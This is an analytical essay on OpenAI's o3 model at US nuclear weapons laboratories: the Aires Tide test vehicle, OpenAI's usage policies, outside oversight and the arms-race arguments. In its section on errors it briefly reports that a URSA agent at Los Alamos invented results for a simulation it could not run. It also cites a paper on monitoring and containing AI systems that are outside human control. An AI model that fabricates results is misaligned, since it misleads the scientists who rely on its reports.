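The NNSA's most prominent public example of AI in weapons engineering is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced in June. Its instruments measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that the three weapons laboratories and the NNSA's Kansas City factory designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026. The NNSA called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission's platform, although by Sandia's dates the work began a month before the President launched the programme.

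Engineers used AI to design the internal structure, decide where to put parts such as sensors, and improve the vehicle's resistance to heat and stress. Daniel Turner, Sandia's lead for the project, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team had connected AI to its simulation tools. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in place without letting it overheat, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options.

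OpenAI's models probably contributed to the project, but the evidence is limited. The NNSA's announcement named Venado and El Capitan but no AI model. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the project's tools. OpenAI has no product with that exact name, so this most likely means o3, the model on Venado. The article doesn't explain which parts of the design the model was used for.

The NNSA also wrote that the team developed Aires Tide seven times faster and 15 times more cheaply than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia estimates that the work, which took five months, would normally take about two years, making it roughly five times faster. Neither announcement gave the underlying costs or explained how much of the saving came from AI. Much of it must have come from 3D printing, since the team printed the vehicle's seven main pieces at once, in less than six days.

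In May 2026 the team dropped two smaller versions of the vehicle from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over Utah and recovered one. AI had helped to produce the design, which, unlike URSA's capsule, was physically tested. The vehicle was also much easier to test than a warhead, because engineers could drop it, measure what happened and try again.

Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that it does not intend to put into production. But the laboratory also presents it as a step towards letting engineers create new weapons systems much faster and more cheaply.

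## The dispute over OpenAI's part in nuclear-weapons work

Few people have argued in public about OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories. Some journalists reacted to it in January 2025, but most later criticism concerns the Genesis Mission, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, or AI in warfare generally. Only some of those arguments apply to o3 on Venado.

### Control of the weapons

Early critics feared that OpenAI's models would end up in charge of nuclear weapons. In *OpenAI Strikes Deal With US Government to Use Its AI*, Tangermann compared the agreement to the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a defence computer starts a nuclear war, and objected to "handing over any amount of control over nuclear weapons" to an unreliable system. Tangermann also worried that chatbots might leak the nuclear codes. Headlines such as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* gave a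 similar impression. IFLScience also mentioned the Terminator films, but said the plan was not to have ChatGPT decide nuclear strategy.

The January announcements did not involve nuclear command and control. Bob Webster of Los Alamos told Vox that people "think we're building Skynet", the computer in the Terminator films, and said this was not happening.

Herbert Lin of Stanford described to Scoles a "stupid-benign" spectrum of uses. Letting AI launch nuclear weapons is at the stupid end, and running a grammar tool on a nuclear-policy memo is at the benign end. Lin was discussing the Genesis Mission and AI in weapons work generally, but the same scale works for o3. Tidying a physicist's code is near the benign end. Drafting a safety analysis for a plutonium facility is riskier, and helping to trace the source of a nuclear explosion is riskier still.

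AI may be getting closer to nuclear command and control by other routes. Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that Sandia researchers are developing AI for threat detection and "decision support" in nuclear command-and-control settings. He does not connect that work with OpenAI. Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace* quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which oversees the nuclear forces, as saying in 2024 that AI would give "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence. The fear of AI in control is therefore reasonable to raise with the Defense Department, but has little to do with OpenAI's agreement as published.

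### Errors and deference

Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound very confident, and experts who are busy or used to relying on the models may not notice. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that follows Lawrence Livermore, makes the most detailed version of this argument. The group was writing about the Genesis Mission at Livermore and did not mention OpenAI, but its examples apply to any language model. A model might summarise a safety requirement incorrectly or rely on an outdated record, and give an answer that sounds more certain than it is. Workers could then get the wrong protective equipment, or a manager could approve a job that should not go ahead.

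In URSA experiments at Los Alamos, an agent invented results for a simulation it could not run. The laboratories have published no error rate for the copy of o3 on Venado.

The usual reply is that the laboratories check results against simulation and experiment. *What and Why* (Dickman, 2025), a Los Alamos magazine article, explains that the laboratory's weapon simulations depend on measurements from its particle accelerators. If o3 gave a physicist a false value for a metal's strength, comparing it with those measurements should expose the error.

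The strength of this reply depends on how easily someone can check the answer. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) discuss problems whose solutions are easy to test, such as finding a faster way to factor large numbers, which could help break codes. They estimate that six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year, for roughly a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. It would hardly matter if 999 were wrong, because the test would reject them.

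Simulations cannot check a model's output in much of the laboratories' work, such as summarising a forty-year-old test report or listing the hazards in a work plan. Someone has to check that output against the original documents, which takes up the time the model was supposed to save. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI warned that human reviewers "may defer to system outputs" or "lack the bandwidth to assess them". Gary Grider was surprised at how quickly Los Alamos staff became dependent on the model, which makes this more worrying.

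The problem could get worse as experienced staff retire. Vox points out that AI can now do much of the routine work that junior scientists once learned from. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, replied that "we need to be intentional about how we train the next generation". If the laboratories fail to train junior scientists well, fewer of their staff will be able to recognise a bad answer.

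The criticism is therefore strong for documents and advice, and weaker for calculations that someone can test. Tri-Valley CAREs wants clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent verification, written records of uncertainty, and accountability when an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong. These requests seem sensible. The laboratories may already have such rules for Venado, but none are public.

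### Preventing war and improving weapons

OpenAI described the nuclear work in its agreement as "reducing the risk of nuclear war". Laboratory staff also talk about improving the weapons. Mike Lang, for example, suggested safer explosives and cheaper components. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a factsheet arguing for more investment, goes further, promising "acceleration across all aspects of the weapons design, experiment, and production phases". It lists Venado among the laboratory's strengths but does not mention OpenAI's models.

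Supporters of deterrence see no contradiction here, because they believe a country avoids attack by convincing its enemies that they would suffer unacceptable retaliation, which requires weapons that work. "We don't build the weapons to do something stupid," Webster told Vox. "We build them not to do something stupid." Wentz, who is outside the laboratories, similarly argues that AI in simulations could reveal weaknesses in the stockpile before they become serious.

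This is a good defence of maintaining an existing arsenal for anyone who accepts deterrence. It is a weaker defence of designing and producing new weapons faster, because rivals may respond by doing the same. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing a wide variety of weapons, including types the United States developed but chose not to deploy, so that no single technical breakthrough could disable the deterrent. They acknowledge that this "could invite a destabilizing arms race."

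Weapons design is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rules. Until 10 January 2024, the company's usage policies prohibited weapons development and military use. A rewrite that day removed the ban on military use, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix explained that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

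| In force | Weapons | Military and national security use |
|---|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | Ban on "weapons development" | Ban on "military and warfare" |
| From 10 January 2024 | Ban on using the service to "develop or use weapons" | No general ban |
| From 20 November 2026 | Ban on "weapons development, procurement, or use", including nuclear weapons | Needs OpenAI's review and approval |

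The current wording on weapons is at least a year old, since it also appears in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), adds that the company may grant particular partners "case-by-case exceptions" for uses it considers beneficial and adequately safeguarded.

Critics objected to the 2024 policy change a year before the laboratory agreement, and their objections were about military use in general. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told The Intercept that the new policy put compliance with the law ahead of safety, since developing weapons is often legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought OpenAI might now support military operations while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons, a position she called disingenuous.

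A more basic difficulty with the agreement is that OpenAI dropped its ban on military work but kept its ban on developing weapons, which is a large part of what these laboratories do. In October 2024, three months before the agreement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to develop weapons. In the same post, it looked forward to working more closely with the national laboratories.

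Designing a new explosive for a warhead is weapons development on any ordinary reading. If researchers use o3 for such work, either OpenAI has granted an exception or its contract with the laboratories overrides its public policy. They may instead keep o3 out of design work, but this seems unlikely, since Vox reports that Los Alamos moved Venado to the secure network for weapons research. OpenAI has not publicly explained how its policy applies. The critics are right that "reducing the risk of nuclear war" is at best an incomplete description of the work OpenAI may be supporting.

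### Reviewing work from outside

OpenAI already had a process for reviewing national security work when it promised to review uses at the laboratories. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote that its product policy and national security teams formally evaluated each potential use against the company's policies and values. OpenAI could do this for Venado without seeing any conversations, for example by approving a project on plutonium ageing from a written description. But it could not tell whether researchers later used the model for something else unless the laboratory gave it records or access.

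No public information shows what the review has involved. OpenAI has not reported how many uses it examined at the laboratories, whether it refused any, or whether its staff with clearances ever looked at records from Venado. Although a complete account would probably reveal secrets, OpenAI could probably publish the number of approvals and refusals without doing so.

*Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, sets out principles that apply to its "current and future" national security partnerships. They should therefore cover the laboratories, although they don't mention nuclear weapons. OpenAI calls itself "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and accepts that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings. It also writes that it should not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor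 can meaningfully oversee their use". It suggests audit logs and software that detects misuse.

There are good reasons to leave oversight to the government. Elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters, and few people would want OpenAI to have a veto over nuclear policy. But if the laboratories oversaw the model's use, they would be checking themselves. Congress or another part of the government could check more independently if it had access to the records. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", but it promises to share what it learns with the company, subject to legal and security limits, and not with the public.

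Tri-Valley CAREs is concerned about public oversight. The group argues that communities near the laboratories rely on environmental documents, safety analyses and public meetings to find out what the laboratories are doing. If more decisions depend on secret data and proprietary software, outsiders will find it harder to challenge them, even if OpenAI reviews every use carefully.

#### The comparison with the Pentagon

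OpenAI separately agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified work at the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. This contract does not apply to the laboratories, which belong to the Department of Energy, but OpenAI's defence of it makes the arrangement on Venado look weaker.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the Pentagon would use its models only through the cloud. OpenAI would run the safety software there and could "independently verify" that the Pentagon respected limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. It contrasted this with unnamed competitors that had relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI cannot run the safety software or verify compliance this way on Venado, which has no outside connection.

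OpenAI also wrote that it had initially held back from a contract for classified deployment because its safeguards were not ready. By then, o3 had been running on Venado's classified network for about six months. OpenAI was presumably referring to work for the Pentagon, but it did not explain why the nuclear laboratories could go first.

Outsiders cannot fully check the Pentagon agreement either. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, and that the public was being asked to trust the company and the government. In September, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* on documents that The Intercept had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. In one of them, an expanded version of a 2025 contract worth up to $200 million, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal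 rates".

OpenAI told Biddle that it had rejected this wording and that the final contract left it out. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon evidently wanted a model that rarely refused, but whether OpenAI agreed to this is disputed.

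This is not evidence that Los Alamos made the same request, though the laboratory would have had a similar reason to do so. Dickman wrote in March 2025 that "specially adapted versions" of mainstream models could handle sensitive scientific data, but did not describe the adaptations.

The criticism of oversight seems to be the strongest objection to the agreement. It does not assume that the laboratories are misusing o3. OpenAI offered its review as a safeguard but has given the public no way to judge whether it works.

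### Competition with other states

Supporters also argue that the United States must not hold back while its rivals adopt AI. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". According to Angry Planet, the Department of Energy had already called AI "the next Manhattan Project" on social media and said the United States would win. Los Alamos calls the situation a "pivotal race to gain advantage" in its 2026 factsheet.

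Generous and colleagues make the most careful case, although they write about AI and national security in general, not OpenAI's agreement. They say that China closely integrates its AI companies with its military, while the American laboratories have limited ability to use the best models. They also worry that if AI speeds up weapons research elsewhere, an adversary could find a way to defeat American submarines or warheads before the United States could adapt them. The United States expects to keep some new submarines in service until late this century, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

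They call it a "reasonable guess" that adversaries are using AI agents on large supercomputers, or soon will be, to produce and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs each week. They give no direct evidence for a number this large.

Of those outside OpenAI and the government who mention the models on Venado, Wentz is the clearest supporter. Wentz thinks such partnerships could strengthen American deterrence but would also give hackers more ways in. A foreign spy might break into a laboratory's less protected networks solely to steal an AI company's technology. If American officials mistook this for spying on nuclear systems, they might retaliate much more strongly. Competition could then increase the risk of the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

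Some people at Los Alamos dislike calling AI development a race. Lang told Vox that it was a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race with China, and preferred to see the Manhattan Project as a model of scientists from many fields pursuing a common goal. That reading is selective, since many of those scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

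Jason Pruet, Lang's predecessor as head of the AI office, was more torn. In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), Pruet said AI was increasingly likely to give countries "strategic and potentially decisive advantages". But Pruet was also "increasingly uncomfortable" with the idea of a traditional arms race, because AI might pose enormous risks to humanity. Managing those risks might require new international agreements.

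Staff also differ on how seriously to take those risks. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the office, told Vox that he had no "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe. Fairchild did not think most colleagues had one either, and could not remember discussing it. Others compared people who worry about AI catastrophe with the Manhattan Project scientists who feared that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

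But two months before Vox's visit, Generous, who works in the same office, had published the paper with Cook and Pruet. They warn that an AI system outside human control might be impossible to deter, because it would not fear punishment as a government does. They recommend monitoring for such systems, studying them on an isolated machine and preparing teams to respond. They thank Lang and Fairchild for "insightful discussions". Vox's portrait of a laboratory largely untroubled by these dangers is therefore incomplete.

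Opponents draw the opposite lesson from competition. In *Letter to the Editor*, republished by Tri-Valley CAREs, Ziomek argues that faster weapons work is especially dangerous now that New START, the last major treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals, has expired. Ziomek criticizes the Genesis Mission, not OpenAI.

The rivalry with China is a good reason for the laboratories to study powerful models and what an adversary could do with them, but a much weaker reason to use the models to produce nuclear weapons faster. Fairchild pointed out that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy in its early days, whereas much of AI development happens in the open. Any advantage the laboratories gained from a commercial model might therefore not last long, and their rivals would still have a reason to build more weapons in response.
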